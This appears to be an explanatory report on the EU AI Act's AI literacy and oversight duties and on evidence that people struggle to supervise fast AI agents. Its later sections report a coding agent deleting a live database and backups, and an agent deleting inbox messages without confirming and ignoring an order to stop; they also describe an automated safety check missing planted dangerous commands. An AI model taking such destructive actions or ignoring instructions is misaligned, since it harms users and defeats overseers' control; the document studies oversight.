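The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that deal directly with what people must know to supervise AI. It places duties on providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and on deployers, which use them in their work.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | When it applies |
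|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Measures to support AI literacy among staff and others who operate the systems for them | Since February 2025; amended in July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, stay alert to over-reliance and stop it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Oversight by people with the necessary competence, training and authority | December 2027 or August 2028 |

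Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, they have had to support its development instead. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that they do not have to guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level. A company can meet the duty by offering a suitable course, even if some of its staff learn little from it, so compliance does not show that they are qualified.

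Articles 14 and 26 come closer, because they concern the particular system that a person oversees, but the same amendment postponed them. According to A&O Shearman (2026), a law firm, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Stand-alone high-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, so an agent that sorts job applications for an employer could be covered, but an ordinary coding agent usually would not be. Even for high-risk systems, the Act sets no exam and does not say how an employer should establish that a supervisor is competent. It also does not treat people who use an agent for private purposes as deployers, so it does not require someone who lets an assistant manage a personal inbox to learn anything.

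AI literacy courses may not be enough to prepare supervisors. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that the evidence for educators' courses comes largely from self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews, which reveal little about what people do afterwards. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who had done a training exercise scored higher on AI literacy than those who had not, but did not rate themselves significantly better at recognising when an AI was trying to persuade them. Neither study was about supervising agents.

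### Can a person keep up?

Article 14 assumes that a suitable person can effectively oversee a well-designed system. Some evidence suggests that agents are too fast for this. Yan's participants took about eight seconds over each decision when they approved every action. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists a case in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds, which would have given a person watching time for roughly one decision.

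Yan recounts another case, in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming, and did not stop when she told it to. She presumably understood such systems better than most users. But her instruction was only a request to the model, and nothing in the software enforced it.

Supervisors may also have too many actions to check. In a typical Claude Code session, the user gives about four instructions and each sets off around ten actions. A person who spent eight seconds on each action could check all 40 in a little over five minutes. But a single instruction can set off more than 100 actions, and some people run several agents at once or leave one working overnight. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. Although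 83% said agents reduced their workload, many found supervising them tiring.

These facts are strong evidence against having a supervisor approve every step, but weaker evidence against having one work before and after the agent does. A person can remove the agent's access to a live database in advance, review a plan without having to keep up with the agent, and check the result afterwards, provided that someone has kept a backup. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were about firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects. Users' willingness to reject plans suggests that they pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to a stream of small ones.

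Training could plausibly improve this kind of supervision. It could teach people the difference between telling an agent not to do something and making it unable to do it. It could also teach them to rule out some actions permanently, which Yan's participants rarely did, and to word instructions precisely. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automated check had let through, it found that the check had usually detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Naming the branches to delete leaves less room for that mistake than asking for a clean-up.

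The automated check also changes the supervisor's job. In the experiment with planted commands, it missed 116, and the human testers had refused only six of those, so a person reviewing everything after it would have added very little. But in an earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, so it is not reliable enough to replace people altogether. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Someone who sees only a handful of serious requests a day might examine them more closely than someone who has just approved 50 harmless ones. Or, as Bainbridge warned, a person who rarely has to act may be out of practice when they need to.

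None of these studies trained people to supervise agents and then measured whether they caught more failures. Such an experiment would be far easier than the equivalent for drones, because researchers can plant a dangerous request in a practice session without harming anyone. Suppose training raised the share of people who refused the request from 14% to 27%. An experiment with about 140 trained and 140 untrained people would have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, though nearly three-quarters of the trained group would still have approved the request.
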